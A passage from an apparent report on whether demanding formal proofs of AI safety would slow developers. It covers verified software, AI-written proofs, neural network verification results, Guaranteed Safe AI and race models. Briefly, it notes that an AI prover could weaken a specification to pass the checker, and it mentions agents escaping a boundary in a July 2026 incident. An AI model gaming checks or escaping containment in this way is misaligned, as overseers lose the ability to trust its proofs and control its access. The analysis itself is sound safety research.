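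Klein and colleagues think prototyping in Haskell saved money. They compare their 2.2 person-years with the 6 spent on Pistachio and SLOCCount's estimate of 4, and recommend the method even for projects that do not plan a proof. A single project can't show that the prototype caused the saving, since the developers may just have been very good. Still, the method resembles that of the Danish students who mixed prototypes with specifications, and it avoids the complete advance specification that Partridge and Wilks objected to.

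### Amazon's case that proof speeds up engineering

Engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, have used formal methods since 2011 (Newcombe, Rath and colleagues, *Use of Formal Methods at Amazon Web Services*, 2014). In *Systems Correctness Practices at AWS* (2025), Brooker and Desai argue that formally checking a design does more than reduce bugs. Engineers tend to leave important code alone when a mistake could lose customers' data, and a formal check makes them more willing to try risky improvements.

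Brooker and Desai give two examples. Engineers working on the Aurora database used formal models to find a way to confirm a distributed transaction with 1.5 trips across the network instead of two. Another team found changes that could increase the throughput of RSA, a common encryption method, by up to 94% on one of Amazon's processors, and proved that the faster code was correct.

Only the RSA example involves a proof about finished code. The Aurora team modelled its design, and AWS's engineers generally check such models by having a computer search the possible states for errors. Brooker and Desai also count random testing and monitoring running systems as formal or semi-formal methods. They reserve proofs of correctness for critical parts, such as the boundary between two customers' programs, where the large investment is worthwhile. Both examples concern how fast the software runs. Brooker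 and Desai believe formal methods also speed up development, but they give no measurement of this.

*Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization*, by Chakarov, Geldenhuys and colleagues, gives a fuller account of one project, the replacement of the AWS authorization engine. The engine decides more than a billion times a second whether someone may use a service or see data. After about a decade of additions, its engineers found it increasingly hard to be sure that a change was safe to release. They spent four years writing a replacement in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, and translating it into Java. The new engine went into service in 2024 and made decisions three times as fast as the old one.

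The new engine has about 2,750 lines of Dafny code, along with 11,570 lines of specification and proof. Chakarov and colleagues report that they have been able to change it quickly since the launch. AWS also says on its security blog that verified code is easier to update and operate. One reason is that an optimisation doesn't change the specification, so engineers only have to prove that the faster code still meets it.

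The threefold gain in speed may not have come from the proof, because a team that rewrote a ten-year-old program without proving anything might also have made it faster. The engineers also had to deal with brittle proofs, which stop working after seemingly unrelated changes. AWS could wait four years for the benefits because the old engine kept working in the meantime, but an AI developer that had to hold back a new model for that long would lose any lead it had.

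A 2020 survey of 130 experts in formal methods also suggests that the benefits take time. Asked when the methods repay their cost, 58.5% answered in the medium and long term, and 15.4% answered immediately. About 57% thought formal methods could definitely or probably bring products to market sooner, while 36% thought they probably or definitely could not. The experts most often blamed the limited use of formal methods in industry on a lack of trained engineers (71.5%), followed by the limitations of academic tools (about two thirds) and the difficulty of learning the methods (63.8%). Only 17.7% said the methods were too slow for the time available to bring a product to market.

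These responses are some evidence against the claim that proof is inherently too slow, but most of the respondents had built their careers on formal methods. Trained people are scarce, so a developer that suddenly had to prove its systems safe would be delayed while it found or trained them.

### Proofs written by AI

People wrote most of the seL4 proof, and AI systems can now do a growing share of such work. Nobody has to trust the AI system that writes a proof, because a separate program checks every step and rejects the proof if any is wrong. The AI system can then use the error message to try again.

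Researchers measured AI's early progress on formal proof with DafnyBench, a set of programs stripped of the hints that Dafny needs to complete a proof. A model has to restore enough hints for the checker to accept each program. The best model in the original study succeeded on about 68% of the programs. When researchers tested newer models in 2025, the best one reached about 89%, according to *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026). Restoring hints resembles repairing a proof after a small change, so AI may reduce that work early. DafnyBench does not test whether a model can change a specification or work on a large collection of connected programs.

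*A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) sets a harder task, in which a model receives a specification and must write both the program and its proof. On 157 tasks from another benchmark, VERINA, the best single model solved 76% in Dafny but only 31% in Verus, a tool for proving programs in the language Rust. It solved 38% of a different set of 4,006 tasks in Lean, a language for writing and checking mathematical proofs, so that figure can't be compared directly with the other two. All three figures are for models from 2025, and later systems have done much better on some tests.

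CLEVER is a benchmark of 161 short programming problems in Lean. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026), an audit of CLEVER, reports that the specialised system Goedel-Code-Prover proved 54% of the programs correct when given working code, while general models proved at most 23.6%. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has since solved nearly all of CLEVER using the checker's error messages.

Results on VERINA itself, which has 189 tasks in Lean, have risen too, though the published figures measure different things. OpenAI's o3 model wrote correct code for 72.6% of the tasks and an acceptable specification for 52.3%, according to Paper Notes' *VERINA*, a summary of the benchmark paper. Harmonic reports in *Aristotle Learns to Code* that its AI prover, Aristotle, settled 96.8% of the tasks. But Aristotle was given the code and the specification and had to prove whether they agreed, while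 o3 had to write them. The 96.8% figure is also Harmonic's claim about its own product.

All of these problems are tiny compared with an operating system. Researchers have started to test AI on larger programs, as in *Vero* (2026), a benchmark for building whole collections of verified software, and *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026). *CompCert4Lean* (2026), published in November, reports the most impressive result so far. Several AI coding agents working in parallel ported CompCert, a commercial C compiler with a proof of correctness, to Lean in six weeks.

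However, the agents were translating an existing program whose specification and proof people had already worked out, so they did not have to decide what correctness should mean or discover why the compiler was correct. Six weeks is also the elapsed time, not the amount of labour or computing used, so it can't be compared directly with seL4's 11 person-years. The result suggests that a developer with a finished proof could move it to a new system much faster than before.

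AI has made similar progress in pure mathematics. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model, many of them with Lean proofs. It warned that the results without Lean proofs could contain errors. Mathematicians usually start with a short statement whose meaning they agree on, such as a famous conjecture. Somebody still has to check that the statement has been translated correctly into Lean, but this is much easier than deciding everything that new software should do.

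### Who writes the specification

Writing the seL4 specifications took about half a person-year. If the tools had already existed and AI had written all the proofs without human effort, the kernel would have taken about 2.7 person-years, 2.2 to build it and 0.5 to write the specifications. Verification would have added 23% to the effort of building the kernel, instead of multiplying it several times. This is close to the 25% extra effort that the formal team at British Aerospace spent on its specification.

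That estimate is probably too low, because the seL4 team also used the proof to correct its specification. An AI prover would find the same mismatches between a program and its specification, but people would still have to decide which of the two was wrong. If they left that decision to the prover, it could remove every mismatch by weakening the specification, and the checker would accept the result.

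Heiser shows how easy it is to leave something out of a specification, even for a task as simple as sorting a list of numbers. The specification has to state that the output is in order and that each number appears as often in the output as in the input. If it required only that the output be in order and as long as the input, a program could answer every list of three numbers with 0, 1, 2. If it also required every number in the output to come from the input, a program could still turn 1, 0, 1 into 0, 0, 1. Even a perfect proof that a program meets either of these weaker specifications wouldn't show that it sorts correctly.

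The benchmarks also contain such mistakes. Aristotle's 96.8% on VERINA consists of 160 specifications that it proved correct and 23 that it proved false. If Harmonic's count is right, about one in eight of the tasks had a mismatch that the people who prepared them by hand had missed. Researchers have also found errors in CLEVER's specifications. CLEVER judges a model's specification by comparing it with a reference specification, so a model loses marks for a correct specification when the reference is wrong.

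The AWS engineers reconstructed their specification from the old engine's code and documentation, then tested it by proving 52 properties that they expected it to have. Then they ran the new engine alongside the old one on real requests throughout 2023, starting with 0.1% of them. This revealed rare behaviors of the old engine that the specification did not describe. The engineers went through eight versions before the two engines agreed on 10¹⁵ requests, about 12 days' worth at a billion a second.

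Testing and validation took a third of the project's effort, translation into Java took another third, and the specification, program and proofs took the rest. Even if AI had done that last third instantly, the project would have gone only 1.5 times as fast. AI could speed up the translation and testing as well, but a test on live requests has to wait for customers to make them. The AWS engineers also had an old engine whose answers they could treat as correct. A developer that trains a model to do something no earlier system could has no such answers to test a specification against.

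## What can be proved about neural networks

The proofs in the previous section are about programs in which a person or an AI system wrote every line for a reason. Nobody chose the individual parameters of a neural network, so a proof about one has to work with the values that training produced. Researchers pose the problem as a verification query, in which they specify a region of inputs and a condition on the output, and ask whether the output meets the condition for every input in the region. A verification tool may find a proof, find a counterexample (an input in the region for which the condition fails), or run out of time.

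### A query worked by hand

Most of the networks in this field combine weighted sums with a function called ReLU, which leaves a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with 0. A very small network with two inputs might compute

y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

Suppose x₁ lies between 0.9 and 1.1 and x₂ between 0.4 and 0.6, and the question is whether *y* is always positive. The simplest method, interval bounds, calculates the lowest and highest possible values at each step.

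- x₁ + x₂ lies between 1.3 and 1.7.
- x₁ − x₂ lies between 0.3 and 0.7.
- Both are always positive, so ReLU changes neither.
- *y* is at least 1.3 − 0.7 = 0.6 and at most 1.7 − 0.3 = 1.4.

This proves that *y* is positive for all of the infinitely many inputs, but the bounds are loose. ReLU changes nothing here, so *y* is (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂), or 2x₂, and its exact range is 0.8 to 1.2. The lower bound of 0.6 would require x₁ to be 0.9 in x₁ + x₂ and 1.1 in x₁ − x₂, which is impossible. Interval bounds don't account for such connections at any layer. If each layer of a ten-layer network doubled the width of the bounds, as happened here, the final bounds would be about 1,000 times too wide.

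Interval bounds on the whole region cannot prove that *y* is always at least 0.7, although this is true. One remedy is to split the region. The same four steps give a range of 0.7 to 1.3 for *y* both when x₁ is between 0.9 and 1.0 and when it is between 1.0 and 1.1. These two halves cover the whole region, so *y* is always at least 0.7. Another remedy is to carry formulas such as 2x₂ through the network instead of plain numbers. The best current tools do both.

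### Why exact answers are hard

Splitting into cases takes much more computation when a ReLU's input can be either positive or negative. If x₂ could go up to 1.2, x₁ − x₂ would lie between −0.3 and 0.7. The network would then compute 2x₂ for some inputs and x₁ + x₂ for others, and an exact method might have to treat these as separate cases. Each such ReLU can double the number of cases, so 30 can produce about a billion cases and 300 can produce about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

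A cleverer method might avoid most of these cases, but probably not for every network, because ReLU can encode logic. Let 0 stand for false and 1 for true. Then ReLU(a + b − 1) is 1 only if *a* and *b* are both 1, and 1 − a swaps true and false. For *a* between 0 and 1, a − ReLU(2a − 1) is zero only at the two ends, so a condition on the output can force *a* to be 0 or 1. These pieces can turn a logic puzzle into a verification query whose counterexamples are the puzzle's solutions. A method that answered every query quickly would therefore solve every such puzzle quickly, and most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists.

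In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz and colleagues presented a tool that worked well on real prototype networks for the aircraft collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu. These networks were about ten times as large as the largest that earlier methods could handle. Reluplex extends a standard procedure for solving linear inequalities. As *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) explains, it lets the input and output of a ReLU be temporarily inconsistent and fixes the inconsistencies as it goes. It splits a ReLU into two cases only when necessary, and often no split is needed.

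An ACAS Xu network takes five numbers describing the positions and speeds of two aircraft and recommends whether to turn. One property to verify is that the network does not indicate that the way is clear when the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. An engineer can write this as ranges for the five inputs and a comparison between outputs. A network with this useful property could still recommend the wrong turn.

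### What the 2026 competition solved

Researchers have compared their verification tools in an annual competition since 2020. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest results. The main part of the competition had 3,373 time-limited queries about 467 networks. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, answered 3,164 of them, or 93.8%. It proved the property in 1,982 cases and found a counterexample in the other 1,182. Both count as success for the tool, although a counterexample shows that the network lacks the property.

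The table gives the winner's results on six of the 24 sets of queries.

| Task of the network | Parameters | Queries | Proved | Counterexample | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classification | 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Photographs, small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.7 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
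| Photographs, Tiny ImageNet | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Photographs, VGGNet-16 | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Three tools answered every query about the ACAS Xu networks, and the winner usually took less than three seconds per query. The winner answered 93.8% of queries overall, partly because many were easy. Almost a third concerned one network that classifies sentences and has only 4,000 parameters. Without those queries, the winner's rate is 90.9%.

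A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The winner proved all 18 properties of a network with 138 million parameters, but left more than a third of the queries unanswered for transformers with fewer than 80,000 parameters. Transformers multiply together numbers that all depend on the input, and straight-line bounds fit those products badly. The comparison is not quite fair, because the researchers who proposed the transformer queries had removed those that a simple method could prove, and each query had a limit of only 100 seconds. But they had also tried to make the transformers easier to verify, using fewer and narrower layers than usual and simplifying one type of layer.

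Another tool, ACT, answered "proved" for all 200 transformer properties. The proposers had also removed the queries for which they could find counterexamples, so a tool that always answered "proved" would get the same perfect score. ACT gave ten incorrect answers on other sets and answered only 24.5% of the queries about another group of image classifiers, so its transformer result needs an independent check.

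Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The winner did so once. A small, separate program checks the Isabelle and Lean proofs described earlier, but a "proved" result from most of these tools means only that a large program reached that conclusion. Many of the methods also assume exact arithmetic, although computers round numbers. Ladner and colleagues hope that future competitions will require tools to produce proofs that others can check.

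AI has begun to help build the tools too. Two researchers at Stony Brook University made the runner-up, vibecheck, in two months with Claude Code. The tool answered 3,108 queries and had no incorrect results in the main part of the competition.

### What the image queries leave out

Most of the queries about photographs concern local robustness. The tool has to prove that the network's label for a given photograph stays the same as long as no pixel changes by more than a small amount, often one or two steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255. This mixes testing with proof, because each case covers a whole region of images but somebody still chooses the cases. Proofs about 200 photographs show nothing about the next photograph a camera takes.

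Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this makes them less accurate. The competition included image classifiers trained by some of the best methods for doing this. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, one of them labelled 83.5% of the test images correctly, while ordinary classifiers have exceeded 95% for years. For 66.0% of the test images, there was also a proof that the label stayed correct under changes of up to two steps per pixel. When the network had to withstand changes of eight steps, ordinary accuracy fell to 57.2% and proved accuracy to 35.5%.

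Large language models are far beyond this range. The largest network in the competition is about the size of the smallest version of GPT-2, from 2019. Kimi K2, one of the models trained with the method from the NanoGPT speedrun, has about a trillion parameters, some 7,000 times as many as that network. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes an attempt to prove that the small GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters, keeps the same choice of next word under very small changes to the numbers that represent the text. At one setting, the method certified 40% of 50 samples. It had certified 54% with a smaller safety margin, but tests had shown that margin to be unreliable, so the certificates depend partly on testing. They also cover only tiny changes to the numbers, and rewording a question changes them by much more.

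### The missing definition of harm

Faster tools would help verify larger networks, but they would not produce a specification. Even if a computer could answer any query about a network of any size, a regulator who wanted proof that a language model does no harm would still have to state the region of inputs and the condition to be proved. The region could be every text up to the model's maximum length, but nobody has a formula for the condition. A nurse and a poisoner may ask for the same fact about a drug and receive the same answer, so no condition on the text alone can distinguish the harmless case from the harmful one. The condition would have to cover who reads the answer and what they do next.

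A computer could check some substitutes. One is a list of forbidden outputs, but a model can usually express the same content in other words. A developer could also meet this requirement by filtering out everything on the list, without proving anything about the network. Another substitute is to train a second network to recognise harmful text and require that it always give the model's output a low score. That condition is precise, but a proof of it would cover only the score, so any harmful text that the second network wrongly scored low would still satisfy it.

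The warehouse cart has the same problem with people in its camera images. One set of queries in the competition is designed to avoid this problem. Its proposers trained a generator, a network that draws a road scene from the distance to a vehicle and four other numbers that vary the surroundings. The tool then checks whether a second network estimates the distance correctly for every scene the generator can draw within a stated range. The winner answered 20 of the 21 queries, proving eight and finding counterexamples for 12. Such a proof is much closer to what a regulator wants than a proof about pixels, but it covers only scenes the generator can draw, so it excludes fog if the generator never learned to draw it.

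### Guaranteed Safe AI and its critics

The generator is a small example of the world model that Dalrymple and his co-authors require for a guarantee. Their Guaranteed Safe AI proposal combines the world model with a specification of acceptable effects on the surroundings and a verifier. The verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification if the world model is right. The specification therefore applies to the consequences of the network's output, where harm occurs, rather than to the output itself.

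For the cart, the specification might be that it never hits a person standing still. The world model could contain three assumptions: the sensor detects a person at 3 metres or more, the brakes start working 0.2 seconds later, and they then slow the cart by 2 metres per second every second. At 10 kilometres per hour, or 2.8 metres per second, the cart travels about 0.6 metres before it starts braking and 1.9 metres while braking. The total is about 2.5 metres, so the specification holds. On a wet floor where the brakes are half as effective, the cart needs about 4.4 metres and would hit a person detected at 3 metres. The proof would still be valid, but it would not cover this case because the world model assumes the braking of a dry floor.

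Dalrymple and colleagues argue that developers should have to provide such guarantees above some threshold of risk or capability. They also think that AI systems with guarantees could remain competitive with systems without them, which would make premise 2 false.

Critics regard the world model as the weak part. Physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of rules that a prover could use, and even with one, somebody would have to measure the starting conditions accurately enough to predict what follows. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk at an AI safety workshop, raises this objection to proposals that would need a formal account of biology. The speaker compares needing such an account to asking for "a thousand years of progress in microbiology" and adds that researchers still don't know what much of human genetic material does.

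This objection is more serious for some tasks than for others. Three numbers were enough for the cart, and engineers can measure all three and add a margin for wet floors. A general-purpose assistant affects the world mostly through what people do with its answers, so its world model would have to include people.

Supporters of formal verification accept many of the specific limits but draw a different conclusion. They argue that engineers have rarely used formal methods because proofs took so much skilled labour, and that AI is removing this obstacle. They also expect attackers to become more capable, which makes sloppy engineering more dangerous. Progress in AI-written proofs supports the first point, but it addresses only the objection about labour. Critics also object that a proof about a system's behaviour can depend on facts engineers don't know, such as whether a floor is wet, and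 producing proofs faster would not supply those facts.

Another reply is to verify ordinary programs instead of neural networks. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark argues against assuming that people should deploy powerful neural networks directly. He proposes using AI to help write ordinary programs, which people would deploy with proofs attached. This avoids having to interpret the network, and it works well for a messaging app or a database. It does not work for tasks such as recognising a pedestrian or holding a conversation, which people gave to neural networks because nobody could write a program for them. *Formal Verification is Overrated* also favours verified tools, but calls building them instead of generally capable AI "uncompetitive".

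Neither side has measured competitiveness. The results for photograph classifiers suggest that critics are right about networks whose own behavior must be proved, since those networks are much less accurate. The AWS authorization engine shows that proved software doesn't always perform worse, which is relevant when the proof covers a conventional program around a network.

### What became of Safeguarded AI

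The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set up a programme in 2024 that could have provided some of the missing evidence. The programme's first director was David Dalrymple, the lead author of the proposal. It has £59 million, according to ARIA's page *Safeguarded AI*. The original aim was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in areas such as energy grids under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement to deploy powerful AI only through a verified "gatekeeper".

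ARIA has since dropped much of that plan. In an interview that ARIA (2025) published in November, Dalrymple explained why it had cancelled a phase that would have funded a dedicated team to develop specialised AI for the programme. He now expected many of the necessary abilities to appear in general models, and thought it more likely than not that ARIA would have selected no team. ARIA redirected the £18 million set aside for this work to tools for modelling and proof. It later cancelled the second phase of its projects on physical systems and moved its demonstrations to cybersecurity.

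*Safeguarded AI*, Nora Ammann's programme thesis of May 2026, gives two reasons for the change. AI had advanced faster than expected, and timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely. Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, now describes a toolkit that would let many AI agents produce proofs in parallel while people check the specifications and assumptions. The programme runs until the end of 2027.

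Safeguarded AI was itself overtaken in a sense, since general models advanced faster than a programme could build specialised ones. This is not evidence that proof slows a developer down, because ARIA was not developing a frontier model and changed course for reasons other than a failed proof. It cancelled the planned demonstrations before they could show whether AI with guarantees was competitive.

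The results so far are modest. One team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes they described. It is now working with companies on applications. ARIA is also putting £22 million into eight new projects to test whether AI can help prove that production software and hardware are secure, including software that contains AI agents.

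Ammann also describes a technique that could extend proof to somewhat larger controllers. It uses a certificate, a mathematical object that is hard to find but easy to check, and whose existence implies the property. Suppose a controller halves the error in the cart's speed at every step. The square of the error then falls to a quarter of its previous value each time. Checking that this holds for every step proves that the error shrinks towards zero, with no need to follow every possible journey. For a complicated system, AI could search for a suitable quantity and a small trusted program could check it. The competition includes an example in which networks control a simulated drone with a certificate of stability. The winner answered all 80 queries and proved 68 of the properties. The simulated drone's physics was itself a small neural network, so again the guarantee applies to a real drone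 only to the extent that the model is accurate.

### Which proofs a regulator could demand now

A regulator could already require proofs about the software that surrounds a model, such as a boundary like seL4's that limits which files and networks the model can reach. Retraining the model would not invalidate such a proof, so the requirement would delay few experiments other than those that need access the boundary blocks. The proof is also meant to prevent the kind of failure OpenAI had in July 2026, although it would have helped only if it had covered the route the agents took.

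Small controllers can also be verified, but here the proof has to be about the network itself. In the warehouse example, writing a new proof by hand for every retrained network would be a heavy burden, but a tool can do this automatically for a network the size of ACAS Xu's. The competition allowed at most six hours for all 186 queries, and the winner needed only minutes. Requiring a proof before every experiment would therefore delay the developer of such a network very little. The main delay would come when a query failed and engineers had to retrain the network until it passed.

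A developer required to prove that a large image classifier is robust might manage it for selected images and modest changes, but the classifier would be less accurate. A rival without the requirement would then be ahead even if the proof took no time. Premise 2 covers only removed or delayed experiments, so it leaves out this loss of accuracy.

Requiring proof that a language model will not cause serious harm would amount to a ban, because no developer can state that property precisely and no tool can handle a network of that size and type. Even a narrower requirement, such as proof that the model never helps anyone make a nerve agent, has both problems. If proof were required before every training run, the companies bound by the rule would have to stop all frontier development. No lead over less cautious developers would be long enough, since the delay would have no known end. Dalrymple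 and his co-authors propose a weaker option, an upper limit on the probability of harm, but developers could not meet that requirement today either, because calculating the limit requires a world model that nobody has. A regulator could instead accept a safety case based on evaluations and expert judgement, but that would mean dropping the demand for proof.

Premise 2 is therefore true of proofs about what a general-purpose model will say and do, but mostly false of proofs about what the surrounding software allows. A law that required developers to "prove their systems safe" without saying which property they must prove could mean either kind of proof.

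## Models and a laboratory experiment on racing and caution

A developer that stops work for a safety check loses its lead if the stop lasts longer than the lead. For example, a developer four months ahead of a rival that advances at the same pace would be a month behind after a five-month stop.

A lasting difference in speed uses up the lead more gradually. Let *L* be the lead in months of the careful developer's own progress, and let the rival advance *s* times as fast. Every month the rival gains *s* − 1 months of that progress, so it draws level after

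*L* / (*s* − 1) months.

A rival working 1.5 times as fast as the leader would take 8 months to close a four-month lead. A rival 10% faster would take 40 months, and one twice as fast would take 4.

The lead, *L*, must be measured in months at the careful developer's current pace. Suppose that developer was four months ahead when both companies moved at the same pace, and a new requirement then makes all its work take 1.5 times as long. Those four months of progress now take it six months, so *L* is 6 and the rival needs 12 months to catch up.

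Repeated stops have the same effect as a lower speed. A developer that stops for one month in every three averages two thirds of its old pace, so a rival moving at that old pace is 1.5 times as fast. If the rival is already faster, even a single stop can bring the overtaking forward by more than the length of the stop. For example, if the leader is ahead by four months of its own progress and the rival is 1.5 times as fast, a one-month stop moves the overtaking from month 8 to month 6.

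This arithmetic treats both speeds as fixed, as did Fox and Sotala's prediction that a team without safety constraints would win. But developers watch each other and decide how careful to be, and game theorists have modeled that decision.

### How a rival affects the leader

In *Racing to the precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. For example, a team with capability 0.9 and safety level 0.8 scores 0.1. A team with capability 0.7 and safety level 0.5 scores 0.2, so it wins, with a 50% chance of disaster.

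A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't care who succeeds, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and his co-authors looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own.

When two teams know each other's capabilities, the more capable one can choose a safety level as high as the gap between them divided by their enmity, *e*, without giving the other a reason to overtake. Suppose the gap is 0.3 and enmity is 0.5, so the leader chooses 0.6. To win, the second team would have to cut its own safety to just under 0.3, which would give it a 0.3 chance of success. If it stays behind, the leader succeeds with probability 0.6, and the second team values that success half as much as its own, which also comes to 0.3, so it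 gains nothing by overtaking. If enmity were 1, the leader could go no higher than 0.3.

In this equilibrium, no team overtakes the more capable one, which cuts its safety precautions to make sure it wins. If developers behave as they do in the model, looking only for cases of overtaking would miss most of the harm, because it would leave out leaders that gave up precautions and stayed ahead.

The table uses the paper's formulas with µ = 2, which makes differences in capability fairly important compared with what a team can gain by dropping its precautions.

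| Teams | Enmity | Disaster if no team knows any capability | If each knows only its own | If all know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Disaster becomes more likely as enmity increases, and usually as the number of teams increases. But adding teams can lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. With µ = 4 and an enmity of 0.5, the risk of disaster is 4.7% for two teams and 4.0% for five. Only weak teams take risks in that situation, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

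Knowing about rivals is dangerous here because a team that finds one close behind has a reason to cut safety. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024), Emery-Xu, Park and Trager find that information about rivals has two opposing effects, since states may also discover that they are far apart and then compete less. They also find that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead in performance greatly raises the chance of victory.

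Armstrong and colleagues did not consider a law that binds only one team, but its effect follows from their rules. Suppose the law holds the more capable of two teams to a safety level of 1, the gap is again 0.3, and enmity is 1. The other team then overtakes it with any safety level below 0.7. It chooses a level just under 0.7, because cutting further would only add risk, and the chance of disaster is about 30%. Without the law, the leader would stay ahead with a safety level of 0.3, and the chance of disaster would be 70%.

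In this case overtaking makes the outcome safer, which contradicts the second half of premise 4. But the result depends on the numbers. With a gap of 0.6, the chance of disaster is 60% with the law and 40% without it. The result also depends on the free team believing in the danger, because a team that saw no danger would take no precautions. Against such a rival and with a gap of 0.3, the leader could win only by cutting its own safety below 0.3. The chance of disaster would be about 70% if it did so, and 100% if the law prevented it. People who fear being overtaken usually have a rival like this in mind, so rivals' beliefs about the danger matter as much as their speed.

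### Where regulation helps or harms

Teams in Armstrong's model choose their safety level once. In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) spread the race over *W* rounds, and developers choose to play Safe or Unsafe in each. Safe play costs *c*, and Unsafe play is *s* times as fast. In every round, developers share a benefit *b* in proportion to their speed. The first to finish wins a much larger prize *B*, which developers share if they tie. A developer that always plays Unsafe loses everything with probability *p*, and one that plays Unsafe half the time has half that risk.

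Han and his co-authors mostly use *b* = 4, *c* = 1 and *s* = 1.5. Two Safe developers then get 2 each from the round, or 1 after subtracting *c*. Two Unsafe developers keep the full 2 each. If one is Safe and the other Unsafe, the Unsafe one keeps 2.4 and the Safe one gets 1.6, or 0.6 after subtracting *c*.

The model has a population of developers who tend to imitate whoever does well. If the prize is large and close, the benefits earned in each round hardly matter, and two comparisons decide the outcome. The first is between a pair of Safe developers and a pair of Unsafe ones. Each pair splits the prize, but the Unsafe pair finishes *s* times as fast and keeps its winnings with probability 1 − *p*. Its average payoff per round is therefore *s*(1 − *p*) times that of the Safe pair, so two developers do better if both play Safe when *p* is above 1 − 1/*s*.

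In the second comparison, a developer thinks its rival is equally likely to play Safe or Unsafe. Playing Safe earns the developer half the prize against a Safe rival and nothing against an Unsafe one. Playing Unsafe earns it the whole prize against a Safe rival and half against an Unsafe one, in less time but with the risk of losing everything. Unsafe play therefore brings in 3*s*(1 − *p*) times as much as Safe play, and imitation leads to Safe play only when *p* is above 1 − 1/(3*s*).

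| Risk of losing everything, for *s* = 1.5 | Better for both developers | What imitation leads to | Effect of enforcing safety on their payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Unsafe | Unsafe | Lowers them |
| 33% to 78% | Safe | Unsafe | Raises them |
| Above 78% | Safe | Safe | None |

If Unsafe play is three times as fast, the boundaries rise to 67% and 89%. By this measure, the faster Unsafe play is, the more risk the developers should accept.

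That measure counts only what the developers get. At a 30% risk and *s* = 1.5, two Unsafe developers get 1.5 × 0.7 = 1.05 times as much per round as two Safe ones. They would gain 5% by accepting a 30% chance of disaster, which is a very bad trade for anyone outside the race whom the disaster would hurt. Han and colleagues report that their results also hold when the setback affects other participants in the race, but those participants don't include the wider public. The first row of the table is therefore not a good argument against regulating AI that could harm the public.

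When the prize is far off, the outcome depends on the benefits of each round, and developers can be more careful than is in their own interest. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) gives the payoffs when a regulator sometimes catches Unsafe play and the offender earns nothing that round. Suppose the regulator catches half of all Unsafe play and *p* is 10%. Two Unsafe developers then average 1.35 a round, and two Safe ones average 1. But a developer that is unsure how its rival will play expects 1.4 from playing Safe and about 1.2 from playing Unsafe, so it plays Safe.

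Much of the disagreement about regulation may come from this difference in time scale. People who expect a decisive breakthrough soon will worry about the first kind of race, while those who expect AI to remain an ordinary competitive business have the second in mind.

Cimpeanu and his co-authors also varied which developers competed with each other. Unsafe play became much less common when a few developers had many competitors and most had few, but not when all had the same number. They suggest that regulators could influence a whole industry through a well-connected minority. This is less relevant to the frontier, where a handful of companies all compete directly with one another.

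### An experiment with 338 people

Simulated developers follow rules set by the modeller, so Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had people play a similar game. They recruited participants online, paired them and asked each to run a company in a technology race. Their main analysis covers 338 people.

A Safe move advanced a company by 1 step and an Unsafe move by 1.5. The payoffs for each round were 1, 0.6, 2.4 and 2, as in the example above. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last, for an average of nine rounds. The company with the most steps won 100 points, worth £2, and tied companies split the points. Only a company that won or tied could suffer a setback, which wiped out its earnings from the race. The chance of a setback was the share of the company's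 moves that were Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

Participants did not play Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, although the researchers had registered that prediction before collecting data. From the second round on, both groups played Unsafe about 56% of the time. The researchers also found no sign that people's general willingness to take risks, which they measured with a choice between gambles, affected how often they played Unsafe, though they had predicted it would.

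The researchers added the 10% group after seeing that participants were not behaving as the original model predicted. This group played Unsafe 64% of the time, a rate significantly different from those of both other groups in simple comparisons. But the researchers ran the three groups at different times, and the groups differed in makeup. South Africans made up 69% of the 10% group and 23% of the 60% group. In the regressions, which control for nationality, age and sex, the differences between the groups were not statistically significant.

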